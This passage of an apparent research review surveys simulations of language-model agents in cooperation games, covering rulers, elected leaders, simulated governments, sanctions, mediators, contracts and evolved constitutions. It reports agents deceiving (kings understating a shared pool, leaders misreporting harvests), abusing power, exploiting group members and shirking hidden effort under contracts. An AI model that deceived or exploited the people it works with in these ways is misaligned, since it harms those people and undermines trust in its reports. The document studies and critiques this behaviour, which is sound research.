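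When kings could lie about the size of the pool, they did in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which encourages peasants to leave more for the king. Lying shortened survival by 0.7 rounds on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the king's share of what the peasants left rose from 56% to 65%, and earnings became less equal.

### Human kings

The simulation is based on an experiment with people that Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) describe in *Bosses and Kings*. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that 19 groups of four people played the king version with the same payoffs, and the human kings took $18.16 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o kings took $17.40, o3 kings $12.60, GPT-5 kings $25.80 and Llama 3.3 kings $60. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* concludes that GPT-4o is the closest to human behaviour.

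That comparison overstates GPT-4o's restraint, because the people played only one round, so a human king would have earned the most by taking everything. A GPT-4o king in its first round has eleven more to play, so a selfish king and a restrained one would act in much the same way. The twelfth and last round best matches the human game, because holding back then lowers the king's earnings. People held back in that situation, but GPT-4o mostly didn't, taking about $75.

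Human restraint also depended on how the game was framed. In another version with equivalent payoffs, each player started with private money and chose how much to contribute to a group fund. Human kings took only $0.63 on average from that fund. People may feel more entitled to take from a common pool than to take money that others have given.

### Elected leaders

If some rulers show restraint and others don't, the people they rule might do better by choosing between them. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. The resource holds up to 100 units and grows by a random factor between 1 and 3 after each harvest. Each simulation lasts up to six cycles.

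At the start of a cycle, four candidates each write an agenda, and the other agents vote. The candidate with the most votes becomes leader, and every agent sees the winning agenda before deciding how much to harvest. After the harvest, only the leader sees how much each agent took. The leader reports to the group, truthfully or not, and opens the discussion. The leader cannot cap harvests or punish anyone.

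The candidates, unlike the voters, are instructed to take particular attitudes to others. An altruistic candidate puts the group first even at its own expense, a prosocial one aims for the good of the group, an individualistic one looks after itself, and a competitive one tries to come out ahead of the rest.

Across all the simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups with no leader and survived 128.6% longer. They also did better than groups with a fixed leader, by 16.7% and 35.5%. But the second comparison averages over good and bad fixed leaders. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest:

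| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived (of 6) | Equality (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

A permanent prosocial leader outperformed the elected leaders on every measure. Elections seem useful mainly as protection against a bad leader when a group doesn't know what kind it would otherwise get. Voters mostly chose prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes.

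It worked less well when the agents could deceive. In groups with one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive candidate, survival fell from 3.9 cycles to 1.8. Voters judge candidates by their agendas and the leader's reports, both of which may be misleading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, individualistic candidates also became serious contenders in some conditions, particularly when deception was allowed.

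One problem with the comparison to leaderless groups is that the candidates harvest too. In an eight-agent group with elections, half of the members are candidates, and some are told to care about the group. A leaderless group has no such members. Where the candidates leaned towards altruism, every type took less on average than the 6.25 units that each agent can sustainably take from a full lake. Some of the gain may therefore come from having restrained members, whether or not they are elected.

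Results from larger groups are better evidence that the agendas themselves matter. With 20 GPT-4.1 agents, leaderless groups emptied the lake in the first cycle of every run, while groups with one prosocial candidate and three who were more selfish completed all six cycles in every run. Four candidates could not have made that difference by limiting only their own harvests, so the sixteen voters must have held back too.

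The other problem is that groups with a leader get an agenda before anyone harvests, while leaderless groups, as in the original GovSim, first talk after the first harvest. By then, the leaderless GPT-4.1 groups had already emptied the lake. A sensible proposal from an ordinary member before the first harvest might have done nearly as much good as the leader's agenda, but the experiment has no leaderless group that talks first.

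Faulkner and colleagues also mention a contrasting result from Port of Mars, a simulation in which agents have to maintain a colony's shared systems. Less altruistic personas made more effective leaders there, perhaps because they were better at coercing others into contributing. The best kind of leader may depend on whether the group needs its members to show restraint or to contribute.

### Oversight by other offices

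Governments also restrain leaders by dividing power between several offices. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) puts language models in charge of institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament, which interact through Concordia, the software library described earlier. The paper compares three government templates, labelled communist, socialist and federal. They differ in how far they concentrate executive power, how oversight works and how they coordinate the economy.

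The labels refer to sets of roles and rules in a program, not to real countries. The results are not evidence of how corrupt any actual government is.

Another language model checked 28,112 transcript segments for rule-breaking and abuse of power. A run counts as a governance failure if that model flagged at least one sufficiently serious case with enough confidence. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed.

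| Model | Communist template | Socialist template | Federal template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, at least among models that don't fail almost everywhere. This holds for GPT-5 mini and Claude, where the best and worst government templates differ by 57.5 percentage points on average and the two models differ by 21. But across all six models, the choice of model matters more, with gaps of up to 57 points between models and 21 between templates.

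Leaving out the models that fail under every template partly predetermines the conclusion, because the template made no difference for those models. The researchers explain the exception by suggesting that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm weak constraints. This is hard to believe of a 4B model, which is small by current standards, when the much stronger GPT-5 mini and Claude failed less often. Under the socialist template, the 9B model also had severe corruption in fewer runs than the 4B model did (50% against 100%).

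The worst template also differed between GPT-5 mini and Claude. GPT-5 mini failed most often under the communist template, while Claude failed most often under the federal one, at twice its rate under the communist one. The percentages are consistent with about 8 to 12 runs per combination of model and template. If Claude had ten runs under each template, it failed in four communist runs and eight federal ones, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. So the ranking of the two worst templates is uncertain even for a single model.

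The low failure rate under the socialist template is better supported. Claude failed in one of ten runs there and in eight of ten under the federal template, a gap that would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time if the template made no difference. The researchers credit distributed authority and collective oversight, but the templates differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate what helped. In further runs with GPT-5 mini, similar failures appeared after the researchers removed the political labels, which makes it less likely that the model was only acting out a stereotype.

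How failures are counted could also distort the comparison, because a longer transcript gives the judge more chances to flag something. Eighteen combinations with ten runs each would make 180 runs, or about 156 segments per run. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of segments at random, 79% of honest runs would count as failures. The researchers checked the judge against human readers on 200 segments and found substantial agreement, with the judge flagging slightly less often than the readers. But a 1% error rate would produce only about two mistakes in 200 segments, so the check could easily miss it. The researchers acknowledge that differences in transcript length may influence the results.

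### Why larger groups are cheaper but less accountable

Subjects who can neither limit nor oversee a ruler may still be able to leave. The rulers in *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) live partly off their followers, like the bloc leaders in Axelrod's tribute model, but these followers can leave.

Each agent either stays independent or joins a group run by one of its members, called the centre. Every group pays a fee of 1 point per round, which its members share equally, and an independent agent pays the whole fee itself. Every group member except the centre also loses 0.6 points per round from giving up control.

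The centre can exploit any member, which moves 0.4 points per round from that member to the centre. Membership is fixed for terms of five rounds, and every exploited member has to leave at the end of the term. After each round, the game continues with 99% probability.

These numbers set a minimum group size. In a group of *m*, an unexploited member loses 1/*m* + 0.6, compared with 1 on its own. Joining is worthwhile if 1/*m* is at most 0.4, which requires at least three members. An exploited member loses 1/*m* + 1, so it would always be better off alone.

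The maximum size depends on what the centre loses when a member leaves. Its share of the fee rises from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* − 1), an increase of

$$\frac{1}{m-1} - \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}$$

This is 0.167 points per round in a group of three and about 0.001 in a group of 30, where it makes little difference to the centre. The gain from exploiting a member is 0.4 points per round whatever the size of the group.

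Suppose that the centre exploits one member for a full term and nobody ever replaces that member. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, the centre's expected gain is

$$0.4\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4) \approx 1.96$$

The higher fee starts after five rounds and lasts for the rest of the game, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{0.99^5 + 0.99^6 + \dots}{m(m-1)} \approx \frac{95.1}{m(m-1)}$$

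Honesty is worthwhile as long as the loss is at least as large as the gain, so *m*(*m* − 1) can be at most 48.5. This product is 42 for seven members and 56 for eight, which makes seven the largest accountable group.

| Group size | What an unexploited member pays per round | Centre's gain from exploiting one member | Centre's loss when that member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
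| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

Members save money by joining a larger group, but each new member makes all of them easier to replace or lose. With three to seven members per group, 30 agents need at least five centres for everyone to belong to an accountable group, and they can form at most ten.

Shorter terms allow larger groups, because a centre then has less time to exploit a member who cannot yet leave. If members could leave after every round, groups of up to 16 would be accountable. With terms of 20 rounds, the limit falls to three. The limit also falls if exploited members don't always notice and leave. For example, if they do so only half the time, it drops from seven members to five for five-round terms.

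### What the agents did with their authority

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations with 30 agents each, all using GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two models in the study. Five simulations started with one centre in charge of everyone, and the other five with 30 independent agents who could volunteer to lead. Each simulation lasted 20 terms. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own total payoff.

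Several centres emerged in all ten simulations, but no arrangement lasted. Groups grew because of economies of scale, the centres exploited their members, the exploited members left, and new groups formed.

| Outcome | One centre at the start | Independent agents at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Terms with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of that size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
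| Share of members' time spent being exploited, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

The 117 terms with several centres support the theory less than they seem to. A term counts as having several centres if it has at least two groups of suitable size, but the theory requires at least five for everyone to belong to an accountable group. Agents spent over 70% of their time alone or in groups that were too large or too small. Even a group of the right size can have an exploitative centre.

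In the simulations that started with a single centre, the centres took 104.4% of what the groups saved. The share can exceed 100% because exploitation moves points from members to centres. The other members ended up slightly worse off than if everyone had stayed independent. This happened in four of the five simulations. When agents started independent, ordinary members gained in all five simulations, but they kept only 8.1% of the gains.

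Starting with dispersed power was therefore slightly better for the ruled, but five simulations per starting condition are too few to be confident about the size of the difference.

To test how much the model matters, the researchers gave the larger GPT-6 Sol the same situations that Luna had faced, including each agent's memories, without showing it Luna's choices. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead (Luna 97%, Sol 99%). But Sol started exploiting someone in 41.8% of 1,988 decisions and Luna in 31.8%, which suggests that a model's eagerness to lead does little to predict how it will use power.

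Both models exploited more often in groups that were too large to be accountable:

| Group size | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Three to seven | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| More than seven | 28.0% | 44.0% |

This matches the direction of the theory, but under the theory exploitation should bring no gain at all in groups of three to seven if members who leave never return.

Sol's timing was also odd for a payoff-maximising agent. A member leaves at the end of the term whether the centre has exploited it for one round or five, so a centre that intends to exploit a member should start immediately. Sol was about as likely as Luna to start in the first round but more likely to start in the second, third or fourth. Since Sol only judged situations that Luna agents had created, the comparison doesn't show how a society of Sol agents would develop.

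### Why leaving is a weak threat

The range of three to seven members assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. In the simulations, centres could recruit replacements straight away, because exploited members left at the end of a term and all agents without a group chose where to go before the next one began. A centre that filled the empty place before the next term kept the gain from exploitation and lost nothing.

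Even a short delay would not help much. Suppose that a replacement arrives one full term later. The centre then pays the higher fee for only five rounds, so the future loss no longer outweighs the five rounds of exploitation at the sizes calculated above. Honesty pays only if

$$\frac{0.99^5}{m(m-1)} \ge 0.4$$

which limits *m*(*m* − 1) to about 2.4 and the group to two members. But a group needs at least three members to be worth joining. No group size would then be both worthwhile and accountable, although every exploited member still leaves.

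The models' explanations suggest that this was an important difference between them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured how much weight four recurring themes had in each explanation, using the 440 situations where Sol exploited someone and Luna didn't. The long-term harm of losing members made up an average of 67% of the weight in Luna's explanations and 3% in Sol's. Turnover and the prospect of maintaining the group's size made up 15% in Luna's and 65% in Sol's. The explanations don't prove what caused the decisions, but Sol's reasoning fits the rules of the simulation better.

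The rules also made replacements easy to find. Exploited members could not immediately rejoin the same centre, but before each later choice of group they had a 50% chance of being allowed to do so again. This was meant to imitate a population that renews itself, since 30 agents with permanent bans would eventually run out of centres to join. New recruits could see the size of every group but not how a centre had treated others, because each member saw only its own exploitation and could not tell anyone about it.

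Gossip like that in the donation game might make leaving a stronger threat, because a centre that exploited one member could also lose future recruits. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues name reputation, auditing, legal sanctions and members leaving together as ways to keep larger groups accountable, but their simulations included none of these.

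## Sanctions, mediators and contracts among language models

In the last simulation, followers could respond to a leader who exploited them only by leaving. Other researchers have let language models fine and reward one another, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign contracts. One study compares several of these mechanisms using the same games and models.

### A choice between two groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. In that experiment, participants chose before each round of a public goods game between a group that could punish and reward its members and one that could not. They preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the final rounds about 93% had joined the group with sanctions, where contributions were close to the maximum.

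In the version for language models, called SanctSim, seven agents play 15 rounds. Each picks a group and decides how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplies each group's pool by 1.6 and divides it among that group's members. Every agent then gets another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend on rewarding or punishing one another. A reward costs the giver 1 token and gives the recipient 1, while a punishment costs the giver 1 and takes 3 from the recipient. The agents cannot talk, their labels change every round, and the instructions give them no goal.

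If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, a free-rider gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. If the other six each use one punishment token against it, it loses 18, which is enough to deter it. If only five do, it loses 15 and still has a small net gain.

| Agents | Contribution (of 20) | Time in sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 or less | Payoff per round |
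|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% at the end | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
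| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models became more cooperative as the game went on. The others are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Contributions from o1-mini fell towards zero, while o3-mini at low and medium effort contributed roughly the same amount throughout. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting, but these two had only one run each, compared with five for the rest.

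High contributions did not always make a society better off. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment destroys four. The average payoff is therefore

$$40 + 0.6c - 4p$$

where *c* is the average contribution and *p* the average number of punishment tokens that an agent hands out per round. GPT-4o agents never punished and kept nearly everything their contributions created. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed almost as much, but they punished so heavily that they earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had ever contributed.

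Models that prefer rewards may not understand deterrence, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect, but the preference also saved their societies a lot of tokens. It is unclear whether sanctions kept the cooperative models contributing, because the experiment never removed the sanctioning group. Llama contributed over 92% of its tokens even when punishment cost three times as much or had a third of the effect, so it may have contributed a lot even without sanctions.

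### Did reasoning cause the free-riding?

GPT-4o sorted the agents' stated reasons into 15 types. Among the four cooperative models, 91.5% of the reasons for a contribution mentioned encouraging cooperation and 0.1% mentioned free-riding. For o1-mini, about 28% mentioned encouraging cooperation, about 28% mentioned free-riding, and 36% appealed to self-interested equilibrium play.

A typical o1-mini explanation was that the others had no reason to contribute without sanctions, so it should contribute nothing. This reasoning is sound within a group without sanctions, but o1-mini had chosen that group, often because it was simpler. It optimised its contribution but neglected the choice of group, which could have made contributing worthwhile.

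Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative, but o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning effort increased. Free-riding was also highest at high effort, although that figure comes from a single run. The reasoning models all came from OpenAI, so something else in their training could explain the difference in cooperation.

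Newer models defect with or without reasoning. *CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in games played once with no enforcement. All but GPT-4o defected almost every time. One explanation *CoopEval* offers is that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced.

The comparison with SanctSim is loose, though. *CoopEval* instructs each agent to maximise its own points, which means defecting in a game played once. The result doesn't show whether these models would join a sanctioning group if they had 15 rounds and no assigned goal.

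### Four games and four mechanisms

Defecting alone was only the baseline in *CoopEval*, whose main purpose is to test whether self-interested models cooperate once a mechanism makes it worth their while. It uses four games:

| Game | If all cooperate | If all defect | The temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 each | 1 each | Defecting against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves it 0 |
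| Public goods, three players | 1.5 each | 1 each | A lone free-rider gets 2 and the others 1 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | Two sellers name a price from 2 to 5. Undercutting 5 with 4 earns 6 and leaves the other 2 |
| Trust Game | 10 each | 4 each | An investor trusts a partner with money, and the partner can keep all 20 |

The mechanisms leave agents free to defect:

- **Repetition**: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
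- **Reputation**: the game continues in the same way, but with random new partners each round. Agents see a partner's recent record and, in a second version, the records of that partner's earlier partners too.
- **Mediation**: an agent can let a mediator choose for it. The mediator's choice depends on how many agents delegate, and everyone knows the plan in advance.
- **Contracts**: agents agree on payments to or from whoever takes a given action. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

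The agents design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposes one and votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group is then offered the proposal with the most votes. The comparison therefore measures both how well models draft and choose these arrangements and how well the arrangements work.

### Why a selfish agent would cooperate

A contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma could require each player to give the other *t* points for cooperating. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each keeps 2 points. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 − *t*, so cooperating is better if *t* is above 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns *t* and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is again better if *t* is above 1. If *t* is 2, for example, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does.

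Signing is worthwhile too, since two selfish agents without a contract get 1 each.

A mediator acts for the players that delegate to it, without moving points between them. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player that delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2, defecting independently earns 1 and cooperating independently earns 0. If the other player defects, delegating and defecting both earn 1. Delegating is never worse than acting independently. A mediator that also cooperated for a lone delegator would fail, because the other player could defect and earn 3.

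Repetition discourages defection because partners can retaliate in later rounds. An agent that defects gains 1 point now, but if its partner never forgives, it loses 1 point in every later round, and it can expect four of those. Even if the partner retaliates for only three rounds, the agent's expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points.

*CoopEval* proves that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish agents. For the first two, the proof assumes that the game is likely enough to continue and, for reputation, that agents can also see far enough back. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. For example, an agent that expects the others to reject a contract gains nothing by signing it.

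### What the models earned

The scores below are payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. Every combination of models played each game three times, except under reputation, where partners changed from round to round.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
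| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts gained much of their lead in the public goods game. That game has three players, so an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player, whereas a contract can charge only the free-rider. In the Trust Game, simply repeating the game did slightly better than mediation or contracts.

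Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate to the mediator, even when it was in their interest. Weak proposals mattered less because one good design on the ballot was often enough.

Contracts divided the gains less equally than mediation did. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than its share under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Under mediation, no model averaged more than 0.87.

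### When partners change

Changing partners roughly halved the score in the Prisoner's Dilemma and eliminated nearly all cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma, although the chance of another round was the same. An agent with a fixed partner can retaliate against a defection itself, but when partners change, deterrence depends on later partners reading the record and treating good and bad conduct differently.

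The models punished defection but did little to reward cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Retaliation probably reduced cooperation further, as it does under image scoring. Scores were lower when agents had details about their partners' partners, although this information should help them recognise justified refusals.

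The models don't seem to have taken the value of a good reputation into account. In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, *CoopEval* found more cooperation when another round was less likely, which should have made a reputation less valuable. Cooperation also tended to be higher when agents saw fewer past rounds, so long records may have confused them. Zhu and colleagues found far more cooperation among strangers with written gossip, which suggests that the form of the record matters.

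### Selection for individual payoff

In the basic public goods game, copying whoever earns most destroys cooperation. *CoopEval* tested whether the same happens under its mechanisms. It started with equal shares of the six models and, at each of 1,000 steps, multiplied each model's share by a factor proportional to $e^{0.1f}$, where *f* is the model's current average payoff.

| Mechanism | Average score with equal shares | Average score after selection |
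|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much, so the other models exploited it and selection drove it out. A working mechanism reverses this by making defecting or refusing to delegate the less profitable choice. Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and the two Gemini versions more than 0.85. As models that failed to delegate became rarer, the rest met more partners that delegated and scored even higher.

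Some models did well at first only because others made mistakes. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation earns. Claude, which *CoopEval* describes as sometimes too nice under contracts, averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3 lost most of its advantage under selection.

This is good evidence that cooperation under these mechanisms can survive competition between the six models, but weaker evidence about competition in general, because no new strategy could enter. In the evolutionary models of earlier sections, mutants often brought cooperation down. *CoopEval* also couldn't run the selection test for reputation, where it was most needed.

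### What a contract cannot see

The contracts in *CoopEval* cover every action an agent can take. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study contracts that leave some actions out. In their example, two firms run a software project together. A contract can require both to take part, but it cannot regulate how hard either one works, because effort cannot be observed.

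Suppose that hard work costs a firm 3 and brings each of the two firms 2. A firm that works hard then loses 1 overall, while the pair together gains 1. Two selfish firms will sign the contract, turn up and do as little as possible. Huang and colleagues call an agent prosocial if it also gives weight to the group's total payoff *W*, so that it maximises

$$V_i = u_i + \lambda W$$

where $u_i$ is its own payoff. Hard work changes this by −1 + λ, so a firm with λ above 1 will work hard although no contract requires it.

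Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no contract can eliminate the loss from selfish play. The proof assumes that every contract leaves some situations in which the best joint outcome is not an equilibrium for selfish agents, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. The importance of the result therefore depends on how often real contracts have such gaps. Huang and colleagues accept that the result fails if a contract can cover everything relevant.

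They tested the idea with five models in 27,000 one-shot games. In the harder version of each game, agents choose both whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, and the contract cannot observe their effort. Agents negotiate either a written agreement that they know nobody will enforce, or one that a coding agent turns into a program that enforces it. The table shows results for the Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort, averaged over the models. A score of 100 means the agents reached the best joint outcome every time.

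| Contract | Told to be selfish | No such instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
| Written, not enforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced by code | 39 | 87 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but scored only 39, because they kept to the terms but put in less effort. In the Stag Hunt, they cooperated 98% of the time and scored 32. When there was no hidden effort, selfish agents under enforced contracts scored only 16 points lower than prosocial ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

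Prosocial agents hardly needed a contract in these games. This is unsurprising, because telling agents to maximise the group's total is close to telling them to choose the best joint outcome. Contracts could matter more in a mixed population. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse and gain relative to the others, and they suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before agreeing to work together.

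Few current models seem to be prosocial unless told to be. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from games with no contract and no instruction about whose welfare to pursue. It was at least 4.1 for GPT-4o but between 0 and 0.11 for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. The instructions in *CoopEval* are therefore probably not the only reason newer models act selfishly in it.

### Enforcement that never fails

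The main objection to the high scores for contracts and mediators is that *CoopEval* makes enforcement perfect and free. The program collects every payment, the mediator always does what it announced, and nobody can bribe either of them. These assumptions remove most of what made punishment hard to sustain in the earlier cases.

By a rough calculation, the Prisoner's Dilemma contract could still sustain cooperation if the program collected a payment of *t* only with probability *q*, as long as the expected payment *qt* exceeded 1. A payment of 2 would have to be enforced more than half the time, and a payment of 10 more than a tenth of the time. Larger payments can therefore make up for unreliable enforcement if agents can afford them and accept the risk. Enforcement costs are harder to offset. Cooperation raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2, so a contract that cost each player more than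 1 point to enforce would leave them worse off than mutual defection. As with the fee for pool punishment, players might have to pay this cost even if nobody broke the rules.

Neither *CoopEval* nor Huang and colleagues tested a contract that works only some of the time or costs something to enforce. The closest test is the comparison between written and enforced agreements in the table above. For agents told to be selfish, enforcement raised the score from 10 to 39. For agents not told to be selfish, an agreement that nobody would enforce raised the score from 9 to 89, and enforcement made no real difference. These agents may have needed a shared plan rather than a penalty.

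Enforcement even did some harm in a fishery based on the one with elected leaders. When the fish regrew at a fixed rate, written agreements increased the total catch, but enforced ones reduced it below what agents caught with no contract. Agents tended to set limits far below what the lake could sustain, and the program held them to those limits. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. The fishery did last longer under enforced contracts (when all agents were selfish, about 8.3 months instead of 6.2), but agents left a lot of fish uncaught.

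## Constitutions written by search, by designers and by the agents

The fishing agents with enforced contracts had to keep to limits they had set too low. Enforcement can't fix a bad rule, so a lot depends on who writes the rules. Researchers have compared constitutions written by a designer, by an automated search that tries many versions, and by the agents themselves.

### Four constitutions for one small society

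In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) place six agents on a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. Three gather wood for a shelter, and the other three gather stone and gems for a market. All six run on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Each turn, an agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. An attack has a 25% chance of killing its target.

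Every ten turns, an overseer program removes the agent that has deposited the least. This makes sabotage tempting, because robbing or killing a rival improves an agent's own rank.

The Stability Score introduced earlier, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C* with a floor of zero, comes from this study. In this game, *P* is the completed share of the two building projects, *V* is the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. The researchers ran the game ten times under each of four constitutions.

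| Constitution | Projects completed | Alive at the end | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% | 0.000 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Found by search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

The zero-sum constitution tells agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and look after themselves. The second constitution has three rules based on principles that Anthropic uses for its models. The fourth has seven rules in order of priority, the first of which begins "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." Its other rules include gathering whatever the team lacks most, broadcasting only after finding at least two needed units on one square, and attacking or stealing only if another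 agent has just attacked.

Specific rules save turns. In one example, an agent under the vaguer rule "be honest" was carrying wood and used its action for that turn to announce that it was on its way to deposit it.

Because the overseer's removals cap *V* at a third, survival adds at most 0.1 to the score. The "helpful, harmless, honest" society and the winner both got that 0.1, and neither had any conflict. The winner's entire lead of 0.307 therefore comes from productivity, which added 0.456 to its score and 0.149 to the other society's.

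The floor of zero also raises the zero-sum agents' score, which would otherwise be about −0.07. These agents completed nearly as much of their projects as the "helpful, harmless, honest" ones, even though they killed one another.

### How the search found its rules

The search starts from the zero-sum constitution. A language model reads a constitution along with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and writes a revised version. The program tests each revision in two runs and keeps the promising ones to revise further. Three populations of ten constitutions develop separately, and every five iterations the program copies the best two from each population into the next one.

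The separate populations are meant to keep the search from settling on a mediocre solution. One of three searches with a single population got stuck at a score of 0.255, with rules under which agents spent 65% of their actions on messages and gifts. The successful search reached 0.254 at its 11th iteration, 0.517 at its 18th and 0.577 at its 23rd, when the rule about depositing first appeared.

Two of the winner's ten runs came from the search that selected it. This inflates its average, because a constitution that scores highest out of many was probably lucky as well as good. If those two runs averaged 0.577 and all ten averaged 0.556, the other eight averaged about 0.551, which is still far ahead of the alternatives. But Kumar and colleagues also give 0.570 as the highest score in any of the ten runs. Two of those runs could not then average 0.577, so at least one of these figures must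 be wrong.

The productivity figure has a more serious problem. The projects need 300 units, so completing 91% takes about 273. Agents gather one unit per turn, and the living agents have only 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns between them. They could not gather 273 units even if they spent no turns moving or depositing. Either the program differed from its description or the figure is wrong.

The comparison with Claude's constitution isn't quite fair either. The search received the score after every attempt, while the prompt that Kumar and colleagues print for Claude never mentions the score and tells Claude that the game has no explicit winner. They nevertheless state that Claude knew the objective.

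The winning rules may also demand little of the agents. Depositing helps the team and protects the agent from the overseer. The only temptation left is to attack or steal, and all six agents have instructions not to do either first. The study never adds an agent that ignores the constitution, so it mostly shows that a language model plays a game better with good instructions.

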